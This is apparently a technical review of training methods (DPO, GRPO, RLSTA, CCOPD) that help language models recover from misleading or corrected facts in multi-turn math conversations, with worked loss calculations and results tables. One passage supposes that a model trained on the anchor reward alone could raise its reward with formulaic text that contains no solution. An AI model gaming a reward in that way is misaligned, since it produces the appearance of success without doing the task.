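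β also affects the speed of training. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows that it directly scales the gradient, the quantity that determines each update. With plain gradient descent, lowering β is therefore partly equivalent to lowering the learning rate. At a fixed learning rate, the model moves very little when β is small, moves the most at some middle value, and moves less again when β is large. Chen and colleagues report a learning rate for DPO but no β, and they describe no search over either.

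Mahadik and Golebiowski (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained models of several sizes from one family on a dense grid of settings. The best learning rate changed with model size, and good settings for one dataset did not carry over to another. Chen and colleagues used the same learning rate for four models from two families, so that rate was probably not the best for all four.

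Tuning may not be the only problem, though. Chen and colleagues used an ordinary learning rate, within the range of 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ that *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) searched for DPO on mathematics. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing the learning rate or β made only modest differences. But its runs were very different from training on 500 misleading conversations, because they used 283,000 examples and started from a model that had already gone through SFT on the same task, paraphrase detection.

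The training was also very short. If each history supplied one pair, a single epoch was about 32 updates for the Qwen models and 38 for Llama. Too little training could explain why DPO failed to help Qwen3-4B, but not why Llama's score fell 21.7 points, because a model that has barely changed doesn't lose a third of its correct answers. Either the settings were too aggressive for Llama, or its own wrong answers were bad examples to train against.

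The comparison also slightly disadvantaged DPO. Chen and colleagues could choose the best of several SFT versions on held-out data, but they trained DPO for one epoch and don't describe choosing among versions of it. A DPO version from earlier in training might have kept some of the gains in sharded conversations with less damage under corrections.

A developer would probably also train a model on its own conversations, whereas three of the four models here trained on conversations that a different model had written. When Chen and colleagues swapped histories between Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B for their reinforcement learning method, average accuracy changed by less than two points, but they did not repeat the swap for SFT or DPO. The DPO results show no clear pattern. Qwen2.5-3B, which trained on its own conversations, lost less than Qwen2.5-7B or Llama did, but Qwen3-4B, which trained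 on another model's conversations, lost the least.

The source of the rejected answers also matters. Chen and colleagues describe them as the model's original erroneous responses, which could mean answers from the model being trained or from the small model that generated the histories. If a 7-billion-parameter model was trained against the answers of a 3-billion-parameter one, part of the DPO training would have gone toward suppressing mistakes that the larger model rarely makes.

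### What a fair retest would vary

A retest would begin with a proper hyperparameter search for each model. The search in *Pre-DPO* (2025) would fit here. It fixed the learning rate and tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1, then tried four learning rates with each of the two best. That makes 15 runs per model, which is practical with a few hundred pairs. The researchers would need to choose the winner by its accuracy on both sharded conversations and conversations with corrections, all held out from training. In Chen and colleagues' results, Llama gained 8.9 points in sharded conversations but lost 21.7 under corrections after the same DPO run, so choosing by sharded conversations alone could favor settings that do badly under corrections.

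Combining SFT with DPO is also worth testing. The developers of Swift, a fine-tuning library, recommend SFT on the chosen answers before DPO, or mixing some SFT loss into DPO to make training more stable. Chen and colleagues describe neither step. In the correction setting, SFT did less damage than DPO for all of the four models except Qwen2.5-3B, so a combination might keep more of the original accuracy.

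Chen and colleagues could also match the pairs better by taking both the chosen and the rejected answer from eight responses to the same bad history, since the model will usually get at least one of the eight right. The two answers would then differ less in style and length than an answer to a clean prompt and an answer at the end of a chat. Comparing the two kinds of pair would show how much of DPO's damage comes from the way Chen and colleagues chose the correct answers.

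Fine-tuning should be tested with several amounts of data, for example 500, 2,000 and 6,000 histories, and with different shares of corrections at each size. Small preference sets are not unusual, and *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) describes one of only 280 multi-turn pairs that trains a model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. But that set trains tone, and a model may need more examples to learn which of two numbers in a conversation is out of date.

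Each of these runs would need several random seeds, histories from both the model in training and another model, and a control trained on the same answers without the bad history. The test conversations could also be more varied. Chen and colleagues built some in which the user gives a wrong fact, corrects it and moves on to the next, but they report results on these only for untrained models and their reinforcement learning method. Their SFT and DPO models had at most about 7 billion parameters, so a retest should include at least one much larger model and one that reasons at length before it answers.

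## Why a model's own wrong answer can be a poor negative example

After DPO, all four models that Chen and colleagues trained gave fewer correct answers when the user corrected facts, although every training pair contained a correct solution. One possible explanation is that the DPO loss depends on how likely the chosen answer has become relative to the rejected one, so it can improve even while the correct answer becomes less likely.

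### What the DPO loss measures

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, define the margin *m* in the loss for one pair, *L* = −log σ(β × *m*), as

*m* = (log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − log π₀(*y*⁺|*x*)) − (log π(*y*⁻|*x*) − log π₀(*y*⁻|*x*)).

- *x* is the input, here the conversation up to the user's last message.
- *y*⁺ is the chosen answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one.
- π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer *y*. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.
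- π₀(*y*|*x*) is the same probability under the frozen copy of the starting model.
- σ is the logistic function, and β is a fixed setting.

Training lowers the average of *L* over all pairs. The gradient for one pair is

∇*L* = −β × σ(−β × *m*) × (∇log π(*y*⁺|*x*) − ∇log π(*y*⁻|*x*)),

where ∇ marks the direction of change in the model's weights that raises a quantity fastest. Each update moves against ∇*L*, so one part of it raises the chosen answer's probability and the other lowers the rejected answer's. The factor σ(−β × *m*) starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows, which gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well.

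Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, after the physical therapy conversation, the correct 3,000-dollar answer has a log-probability of −60 and the wrong 600-dollar answer has one of −20. These numbers are invented, but the wrong answer would usually be the likelier one, because the model wrote it in this very conversation. Two quite different results of training then give the same loss:

| | Before training | Correct answer falls | Correct answer rises |
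|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the correct answer | −60 | −62 | −58 |
| Log-probability of the wrong answer | −20 | −40 | −36 |
| β × *m* | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.153 | 0.153 |

In the middle column, the correct answer becomes about seven times less likely, but the loss drops by more than three quarters because the wrong answer's probability falls much further. The wrong answer is still far more likely than the correct one in both outcomes.

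An update can make the correct answer less likely, even though part of the update raises its probability, because both answers depend on the same weights. If *g*⁺ and *g*⁻ are the gradients of the correct and wrong answers' log-probabilities, a small update on this pair changes the correct answer's log-probability in proportion to |*g*⁺|² − *g*⁺·*g*⁻. This is negative when *g*⁻ points in much the same direction as *g*⁺ and is longer. The part of the update that lowers the wrong answer's probability then lowers the correct answer's by more than the other part raises it.

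### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this *likelihood displacement*, in which the loss improves while the chosen answers become less likely on average. It is common, and *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven works that describe DPO lowering the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answers.

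When the chosen answer loses probability, other answers gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the answers that gain are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their simplest test, they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" to "Never". Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

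The same thing happened on a larger scale when they trained models to refuse unsafe requests. For over 70 percent of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, one slightly better than the other. DPO cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, although the training was meant only to teach refusal.

Displacement doesn't always reduce accuracy in mathematics, because a correct solution can take many forms, and probability may only move from one wording of the 3,000-dollar answer to another. But a problem usually has far more wrong answers than right ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this point and cites four works that found DPO tends to weaken models' mathematics and reasoning.

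### What could go wrong with conversation pairs

Researchers have demonstrated displacement in general, but it is a conjecture that displacement explains the DPO results on misleading histories. Chen and colleagues report accuracy but not the log-probabilities of the two answers, so we don't know whether the correct solutions became more or less likely during training.

One possible reason is that the two answers overlap. In the therapy pair, both answers reach 24 hours and 3,000 dollars, but the wrong one then multiplies by 0.2. If the two answers begin with identical tokens, the gradients of those tokens cancel. Once the wording diverges, DPO lowers the probability of everything that follows in the rejected answer, including the correct step that 24 × 125 is 3,000. Pairs from the correction setting, which can differ in a single outdated number, may overlap even more, which would fit the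 finding that DPO did most of its damage there.

Shared wording alone is a poor guide to the risk, though. Razin and colleagues ranked training pairs by how many edits turn one answer into the other. This ranking did not predict displacement, but a score based on the model's internal vectors did. They add up the vectors that the model computes along each answer to get *H*⁺ for the chosen answer and *H*⁻ for the rejected one. The score is *H*⁺·*H*⁻ − |*H*⁺|², which has the same form as the gradient expression above with the sign reversed. In tests on subsets of 512 pairs, the chosen answers lost more probability as the score rose. High-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, as the therapy pair does.

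The chosen answer could also be a bad fit for the conversation, because a reply to the full prompt may be very unlikely after five messages of chat. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the starting model in response to the same input. When that isn't possible, Rafailov and colleagues reduce the mismatch by first fine-tuning the starting model on the chosen answers. Chen and colleagues describe no such step. Nobody has separated this effect from the effect of overlap between the two answers in conversation data. The two explanations partly conflict, because a chosen answer that closely resembles the model's own wrong reply is less likely to be a bad fit for the same conversation.

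Finally, the training may mostly teach the model what to avoid. Making the 600-dollar answer less likely does not by itself favour 3,000 dollars over 2,400, which a model would get by charging John the insurer's 80 percent. *ACPO* (2026) tracked each answer's implicit reward in models that handle images and text. This reward is β times the change in the answer's log-probability, so it starts at zero. Under standard DPO, the chosen answer's reward rose briefly and then declined to about 2, while the rejected answer's reward fell to −25. Nearly all of the gap therefore came from suppressing the rejected answer. The chosen answer still ended up more likely than at the start, so this was not displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition.

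Researchers could test these explanations on conversations where they control the error. Lin and colleagues build such conversations for evaluation. The user states the full problem, an inserted assistant message gives a wrong number as its checked answer, and the user then asks for the final answer. Measuring the probabilities of the right and wrong answers before and after DPO would show whether the right one had become less likely.

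### Fixed corrections and new mistakes

An older explanation for why training on corrections can fail applies to SFT as well as DPO. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, studied programs that learn to act by copying an expert, for instance in a racing game. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations the expert reaches, it can make up to *T*²ε extra mistakes over *T* steps, because one mistake leads to situations missing from the training data, where it makes more. With an error rate of 1 percent and ten steps, the bound is one extra mistake, compared with 0.1 if mistakes didn't compound.

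Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner act, asks the expert for the right action in every situation the learner reached, adds these examples to the data and trains again. Fine-tuning on conversations that contain mistakes follows the same idea, with the answer to the full prompt serving as the expert's action. But if the researchers collect the conversations only once, the mistakes in them come from the model before training (or from another model) and may not match the mistakes the trained model makes.

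*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) showed this mismatch in a language model. Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a mathematics problem, then received a message saying that the solution might contain an error and asking for a rewrite. The message was the same whether or not the first answer was right.

| Training (accuracy in percent) | First attempt | Second attempt |
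|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 |
| SFT on the model's successful revisions | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with correct ones | 52.4 | 54.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |

The third row is the closest to the SFT data that Chen and colleagues built. Nearly all of the improvement in that row came from changing fewer correct answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8 to 3.6 percent, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6 to 5.4 percent.

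Kumar and colleagues then found that, as training went on, the fine-tuned model got better at correcting first attempts written by the original model and worse at correcting its own. They saw the same pattern in code. Fine-tuning on paired answers raised the success rate at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3 to 59.8 percent. But when the model revised its own programs, the second attempt scored 1.8 points lower than the first, whereas before training it had scored 3.0 points higher.

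SCoRe uses reinforcement learning on attempts that the model has just written. Ordinary reinforcement learning on such attempts taught the model to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged. SCoRe therefore begins by rewarding the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's. It then rewards both attempts, with a bonus for correcting a wrong answer and a penalty for changing a right answer into a wrong one. On code, the second attempt scored 12.2 points higher than the first after training.

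These results are from 2024 and from a model now far behind the best, so the mismatch matters more than the exact numbers. Several of the 2026 methods for misleading histories at least partly avoid the mismatch by having the model write new answers during training. It may also be a smaller problem in this setting, since swapping histories between two models barely changed Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning results. New facts from a user also give the model much more information than a general warning that something may be wrong.

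### When a model's own errors work well

Developers have good reasons to use a model's own wrong answers. Collecting them takes almost no extra work, since the researchers already sample answers to find out which histories are harmful. Unlike unrelated bad answers, they also contain the failure that the training is meant to remove, such as the invented insurance.

A model's own wrong answers can work well as negative examples in ordinary mathematics too. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each problem several times, then paired a random correct answer with a random wrong one. Plain DPO on a fixed set of these pairs raised accuracy on the 500 problems in Math500 from 47.4 to 53.7 percent. Both answers in each pair were replies to the same input, unlike those in the conversation pairs that Chen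 and colleagues used. This suggests that the trouble with the conversation pairs may lie more in how the answers were matched than in the wrong answer itself.

A developer could instead take the rejected answer from a weaker model. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) paired answers by GPT-4.1 with answers by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and answers by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 with answers by its 0.6-billion-parameter version. This method needs no verifier because it assumes the stronger model's answer is better. The researchers added the pairs to the existing preference data for Olmo 3 7B. They then had GPT-4.1 compare the trained model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with the same model's reply to that request alone. A score of 50 percent means the conversation did not make the replies worse.

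DPO without the new pairs scored 35.0 percent, and adding 20,000 conversations raised the score to 44.2. Scores on tests of knowledge and instruction-following barely changed. SFT on 10,000 conversations produced a larger gain, from 30.1 to 42.9, but lowered the score on each of those tests by about five points.

This is encouraging for DPO on conversations, but it is not a test of misleading histories. Graf and colleagues had a strong model write the earlier replies in the evaluation, and every final request made sense without those replies. They also did not compare against the model's own wrong answers. A weaker model's answer differs from the chosen one in knowledge, style and much else, so training on such a pair teaches general quality and may do little to teach the model to drop an old assumption.

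*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that handle images and text, finds that training against very weak answers that the model would hardly ever give can produce large, noisy updates that destabilise it. A model's own recent mistakes are much less likely to cause this, because the model does produce them.

### Remedies for displacement

The most direct remedy adds an SFT term to the loss, λ × (−log π(*y*⁺|*x*)), which grows when the chosen answer becomes less likely. In the worked example, the DPO loss fell by 0.54 while the correct answer lost 2 points of log-probability. With any λ above 0.27, the total loss would have been higher after that change than before training. Some versions average the term over the answer's tokens, and λ would then have to exceed 27 for a 100-token answer.

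Tests of this remedy and similar ones have given mixed results:

- Razin and colleagues found that an SFT term prevented the fall in refusals. Training on only the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest similarity scores worked better.
- Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit on mathematics. Their chosen answers had not lost much probability in the first place, so the term had little to fix.
- Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared 20 versions of DPO on GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DPOP, which penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability, scored 3.85 points above plain DPO, and ORPO, which builds SFT into the loss, scored 4.12 points above it. Neither gain was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but with five runs per version the test could easily have missed a real improvement of that size.
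- *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that adding a likelihood term roughly halved plain DPO's scores on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of open-ended chat.
- *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that an SFT term largely kept the chosen answers from losing probability, but it includes no run without the term for comparison.

The term seems to protect the chosen answer, but that doesn't reliably make the model better. Filtering seems to work better in Razin and colleagues' experiment, but it discards most of the data. Keeping 5 percent of Chen and colleagues' 500 histories would leave 25 pairs, so filtering would need a much larger starting collection.

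The evidence for fresh sampling is stronger, at least on mathematics. Lanchantin and colleagues repeated their DPO experiment but regularly replaced the model that wrote the answers with the latest version of the one in training. Accuracy on Math500 was 58.9 percent when they did this every 100 updates and 58.7 percent when they did it after every update, compared with 53.7 percent for the fixed set. GRPO reached 58.1 percent, so most of reinforcement learning's advantage over ordinary DPO seems to come from fresh answers rather than its different loss.

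With this kind of training, DPO sometimes diverged suddenly, and answers could shrink to almost nothing when the researchers never updated the reference copy. The equivalent for misleading histories would be to rebuild the pairs every round from the current model's own answers to each bad conversation. This would address both the mismatched contexts and the outdated mistakes, though the two answers in each pair might then overlap even more. Chen and colleagues report no DPO run of this kind.

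## Rewarding answers that fit the single-prompt solution

Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning rather than DPO to train models on fresh answers to bad conversations. They published their method, reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors (RLSTA), in July 2026 in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics venue. The method builds on GRPO, which in its plain form scores each of eight answers to the same misleading history only on whether it is correct. RLSTA adds a second score for how well the answer fits what the starting model would write if it saw the full prompt.

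This avoids two of the suspected problems with the DPO pairs, because all eight answers reply to the same conversation and the current model writes them. The earlier replies still come from stored conversations.

### The two rewards

The first reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second, the anchor reward, is

*R*ₛ = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the answer and each *p* is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to one of those tokens, given the full prompt and the answer up to that point. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. It lies between 0 and 1, and a long answer gets no penalty simply for having more tokens.

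The frozen model is used only to score answers. The training program gives it the full prompt followed by the finished answer and records the probability it assigns to each token. In the physical therapy example, the full prompt never mentions insurance. An answer that calculates 24 × 125 = 3,000 and stops there gets a high anchor reward. An answer that goes on to mention insurance gets a lower one because it contains a few tokens to which the frozen model assigns very low probability.

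The reduction is usually small. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, so its anchor reward is 0.90. If one of those tokens had a probability of 0.001 instead, the reward would be 0.84. The low probabilities also tend to affect only a few tokens. Once the answer has mentioned insurance, the frozen model predicts the rest from text that includes that sentence, so multiplying by 0.2 may no longer be unlikely.

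The total reward is the correctness reward plus one eighth of the anchor reward, where eight is the number of answers in the group.

### A worked group of eight

GRPO turns each reward into an *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Further terms limit how much the model can change.

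The table uses invented anchor rewards for eight answers, labelled A to H, to the therapy conversation. The third column gives the advantages if only A and B are correct, and the last column gives them if all eight are correct or all eight are wrong.

| Answer | Anchor reward | Advantage if only A and B are correct | Advantage if all are correct or all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1.76 | 2.37 |
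| B | 0.70 | 1.70 | −0.79 |
| C | 0.80 | −0.56 | 0.79 |
| D to H | 0.72 each | −0.58 | −0.47 |

In the mixed group, an answer's advantage depends almost entirely on whether it is correct. Plain GRPO would give A and B an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58, and the anchor reward only slightly favours A over B. Answer C fits the full prompt better than B does, but training still makes it less likely because it is wrong.

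Chen and colleagues chose the weight of one eighth so that a correct answer would always have a positive advantage. This is true as long as at least one of the eight answers is wrong. Before the division by the standard deviation, a correct answer's advantage is

*w*/8 + (*s* − *s̄*)/8,

where *w* is the number of wrong answers in the group, *s* is the answer's own anchor reward and *s̄* is the group's average anchor reward. Because anchor rewards lie between 0 and 1, the second term can't fall as low as −1/8, and a single wrong answer is enough to outweigh it.

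If all eight answers are correct, the first term is zero and the claim fails. Answer B then gets a negative advantage, and training makes it less likely even though it is correct. The division also cancels the weight of one eighth, so the anchor reward acts at full strength. All-correct groups become more common as training succeeds, since a model that is correct 90 percent of the time gets all eight answers correct in 43 percent of groups. This is probably harmless for accuracy, because the answers that become more likely are also correct, but it pulls the model towards its old single-prompt style.

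Groups in which every answer is wrong matter more, because plain GRPO gets no training signal from them. RLSTA still ranks the eight answers by how well they fit the full prompt, which can move the model away from the invented insurance before it has produced a correct answer. This ranking can also reinforce a wrong answer that fits the full prompt well.

### Mathematics scores against plain GRPO

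Chen and colleagues trained the same four models with plain GRPO and with RLSTA, using the same filtered histories as for SFT and DPO. Both methods used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 16.

| Accuracy on mathematics (percent) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharded, untrained | 49.3 | 63.8 | 77.2 | 47.0 |
| Sharded, after GRPO | 63.6 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 60.8 |
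| Sharded, after RLSTA | 71.5 | 85.7 | 90.3 | 64.9 |
| Correction, untrained | 60.3 | 66.9 | 81.4 | 58.5 |
| Correction, after GRPO | 73.4 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 62.0 |
| Correction, after RLSTA | 74.5 | 82.2 | 89.8 | 64.0 |

Plain GRPO accounts for most of the improvement, raising sharded accuracy by an average of 12.8 points, while the anchor reward added another 6.0. GRPO also beat SFT for every model in both settings, and unlike SFT and DPO, it never lowered a mathematics score.

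The anchor reward raised all four models' scores in sharded conversations, by 4.1 to 7.9 points. In the correction setting, it added less than one point on average, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.2 percent with RLSTA, compared with 83.6 percent with plain GRPO. Differences this small could easily be due to chance on this test. The sharded gains are more convincing because they are larger and consistent across all four models.

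The anchor reward may do less under corrections because a wrong answer can use the right method with an outdated number. If the user first gives a price of 90 dollars and later corrects it to 125, an answer that still uses 90 conflicts with the full prompt in only one or two tokens, so the average over the whole answer hardly changes. Another possible reason is that the training data contained fewer corrections than sharded conversations. Chen and colleagues did not test either explanation.

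They also compared RLSTA with RLAAR, a reinforcement learning method that rewards a model for declining to answer while information is still missing. With Qwen2.5-7B, sharded accuracy on mathematics was 72.8 percent of full-prompt accuracy before training, 95.0 percent after RLAAR, and 100.1 percent after RLSTA. The RLAAR figure comes from that method's own paper, so differences in test setup may explain part of the gap. Declining to answer is also of little use in the correction setting.

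The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length before answering or reply directly. They trained it with long reasoning switched off and tested it both ways. In tests with reasoning switched on, the training raised sharded accuracy from 78.8 to 92.0 percent and accuracy under corrections from 86.8 to 94.1 percent. The training therefore helped even when the model reasoned at length, which it had not done on these histories during training.

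### Training without a verifier or a filter

Checking answers automatically is easy for word problems and hard for most other requests, so Chen and colleagues also trained a version of RLSTA on the anchor reward alone. It was nearly as accurate as the full method. This makes sense for problems that the starting model usually solves from the full prompt, since the answers to which it assigns high probability given that prompt are usually correct.

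That version still depended indirectly on a verifier, which the researchers had used to filter the histories, so they ran a second experiment without the filter. All the methods did worse on the unfiltered histories, but RLSTA without a verifier still did about as well as plain GRPO with one. This is better evidence that the method could work where nobody can check the answers, although the experiment still used mathematics.

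A model trained on the anchor reward alone could in principle raise its reward with formulaic or repetitive text that contains no solution, because averaging the token probabilities favours predictable wording. Accuracy held up in these runs, so this can't have happened on a large scale. It might be a bigger problem in longer training or in open-ended writing, where predictable text is often bad.

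### Histories and users the model did not train on

RLSTA seems to work even when a model trains on another model's mistakes. When Chen and colleagues swapped histories between two models, Qwen2.5-3B scored 69.0 percent on sharded mathematics after training on Llama-3.2-3B's conversations, compared with 71.5 percent after training on its own. Llama scored higher with Qwen's conversations (64.9 percent) than with its own (60.9 percent). A developer could therefore collect one set of bad conversations and reuse it for several models, filtering it separately for each.

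In a self-distillation experiment, by contrast, newly written replies worked better than fixed ones. Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained Llama-3.1-8B to match its own single-prompt behaviour and reached 60.0 percent in sharded conversations when the earlier replies came from a fixed collection, but 71.7 percent when the model wrote them anew. This is compatible with the RLSTA result because the fixed replies only declined to answer yet and contained none of the premature guesses that make RLSTA's stored conversations useful.

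RLSTA also helped when the user mixed new facts with corrections. In one test, the user states every fact of a problem with a wrong value, one per message, and then corrects them one by one. In another, the user corrects each wrong value before moving on to the next fact, for example by saying that a therapy lasted eight weeks and then that it lasted six. None of the models had trained on either pattern.

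| Accuracy on mathematics (percent) | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections at the end, untrained | 47.6 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Corrections at the end, after RLSTA | 66.5 | 79.4 | 85.8 |
| Immediate corrections, untrained | 47.1 | 54.2 | 61.5 |
| Immediate corrections, after RLSTA | 57.2 | 60.0 | 86.3 |

Every score rose, but the gains on problems with immediate corrections were modest for the two older models. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 60.0 percent of those problems correctly, compared with 85.7 percent in ordinary sharded conversations. There is no plain GRPO result for these tests, so it is unclear how much the anchor reward contributed.

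The training did little harm to accuracy on single prompts. Across six models, average single-prompt accuracy in mathematics went from 82.6 to 83.1 percent, and no model lost more than about one point. But in a test where a simulated user chose which fact to reveal next, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 44.3 to 65.4 percent in conversation and fell from 78.2 to 75.4 percent on single prompts. The model also wrote about 17 percent more text per conversation.

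### A rerun with smaller gains

Zheng and colleagues trained their two Qwen2.5 models with SFT, GRPO and RLSTA, using 100 updates for each method. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they trained a separate version for each kind of task (mathematics, function calls, database queries and code).

RLSTA scored highest for both models, followed by GRPO and then SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average sharded score over the four tasks was 52.8 percent before training, 53.0 after SFT, 55.2 after GRPO and 57.6 after RLSTA. For Qwen2.5-3B, the scores were 43.5, 43.3, 46.1 and 47.9. RLSTA beat GRPO on every task for both models, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

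The gains were much smaller, as the mathematics scores show most directly:

| Gain in sharded mathematics (points) | After GRPO | After RLSTA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Chen and colleagues | 14.3 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Zheng and colleagues | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues | 16.5 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Zheng and colleagues | 2.7 | 6.5 |

The most likely reason is that reinforcement learning barely trained the model in the rerun. Zheng and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the model's own weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than training all the weights. Zheng and colleagues used a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for SFT and MAIGO, but 3 × 10⁻⁷ for GRPO and RLSTA, about 17 times lower. Chen and colleagues also used the lower rate, but they don't describe any added weights, so they probably trained the whole model.

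A hundred updates may also be too few. Lin and colleagues found that their GRPO run needed about 400 updates to reach its main range of rewards. That run raised Qwen3-8B's sharded mathematics score from 65.9 to 74.8 percent, a gain between those of the other two groups. Giving every method the same number of updates favours methods that learn quickly, and a reward for the whole answer provides much less information per update than a target for every token.

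The choice of conversations could explain why the gain from plain GRPO shrank much more than the extra gain from the anchor reward. Zheng and colleagues mention no filter for harmful histories, and Qwen2.5-7B already solved most of their sharded mathematics problems before training. Many groups of eight answers may therefore have been all correct, which would leave plain GRPO with nothing to learn from, while RLSTA still had the anchor reward.

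The tests also differed. Zheng and colleagues let a simulated user choose the order of the facts and sampled replies at a higher temperature, making them more random, while Chen and colleagues mostly used a fixed order. The simulated user is unlikely to be the main reason, because RLSTA still raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 21.1 points in the test where the user chose what to reveal.

Results from two groups now support RLSTA's advantage over plain GRPO, but they don't both support a gain of 20 points. A rerun with the original filter, several hundred updates and a learning rate suited to LoRA would show whether the larger gains can be reproduced.

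### What the anchor can't supply

RLSTA is unlikely to teach a model to solve problems it fails when given the full prompt. If the starting model never solves a problem, the filter removes that problem from the training data. Without the filter, the anchor reward favours whichever wrong solution the starting model is most likely to produce. Chen and colleagues list this dependence on single-prompt ability as the method's main limitation.

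The problem also affects questions that the model solves only sometimes, some of which pass the loose filter. If the starting model is wrong more than half the time even with a clean prompt, its probabilities are a poor guide to the correct answer. This affects every group when there is no verifier, but matters mainly in groups where all eight answers are wrong when there is one. Keeping only problems that the model nearly always solves from the full prompt would make the anchor more reliable but leave fewer examples.

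Chen, Wu and Leskovec have a different objection to methods that use GRPO in this setting, including RLSTA. They argue that generating whole conversations during training takes a lot of compute and that a single reward at the end carries too little information. The first point hardly applies to RLSTA, which generates only the last reply, but the second does. The anchor calculation produces a probability for every token, including the one where the insurance first appears, but RLSTA averages them into one number and applies the resulting advantage to the whole answer. As with DPO, training therefore also lowers the probability of the correct steps in a wrong answer. Correct answers in the same group contain those steps too and raise their probability again, but this works only if the model has already written some correct answers.

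## Matching the answer the model gives to a clean prompt

Lin and colleagues also compare the model with a frozen copy that sees the full prompt, but they keep a separate comparison for each token, whereas RLSTA averages the comparison into one reward. They published their self-distillation method, canonical-context on-policy distillation (CCOPD), in May 2026 and revised the paper in October. CCOPD, which takes the full prompt as its canonical context, raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on sharded mathematics from 65.9 to 82.5 percent, more than SFT or GRPO did in the same experiment.

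### How two copies of a model score one answer

The student reads a finished sharded conversation, including the model's earlier mistakes, and writes a final answer. The teacher, the frozen copy, only scores that answer. RLSTA needs just the frozen model's probabilities for the tokens in the answer, but CCOPD uses both models' probabilities for every possible next token. Because the training uses LoRA, the program doesn't need a second model in memory. It switches the added weights off to get the teacher and on to get the student.

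The loss is

*L* = (1/*T*) × Σₜ *D*(*p*ₜ ‖ *q*ₜ), where *D*(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) × log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)).

- *T* is the number of tokens in the student's final answer.
- *p*ₜ(*v*) is the student's probability for token *v* at position *t*, given the conversation and the answer so far.
- *q*ₜ(*v*) is the teacher's probability for the same token, given the full prompt and the same answer so far.
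- *D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

This order, with the student's probabilities as the weights, is the *reverse* KL divergence. It is large when the student gives a high probability to a token whose probability under the teacher is close to zero. The *forward* KL divergence, *D*(*q* ‖ *p*), uses the teacher's probabilities as the weights.

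Suppose the student's answer to the physical therapy problem so far reads "The sessions cost 3,000 dollars, so John pays", and the vocabulary has only three words. The probabilities are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Next word | Student | Teacher | Contribution to *D* | Student after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.30 | 0.90 | −0.33 | 0.49 |
| 600 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 2.04 | 0.39 |
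| 2,400 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

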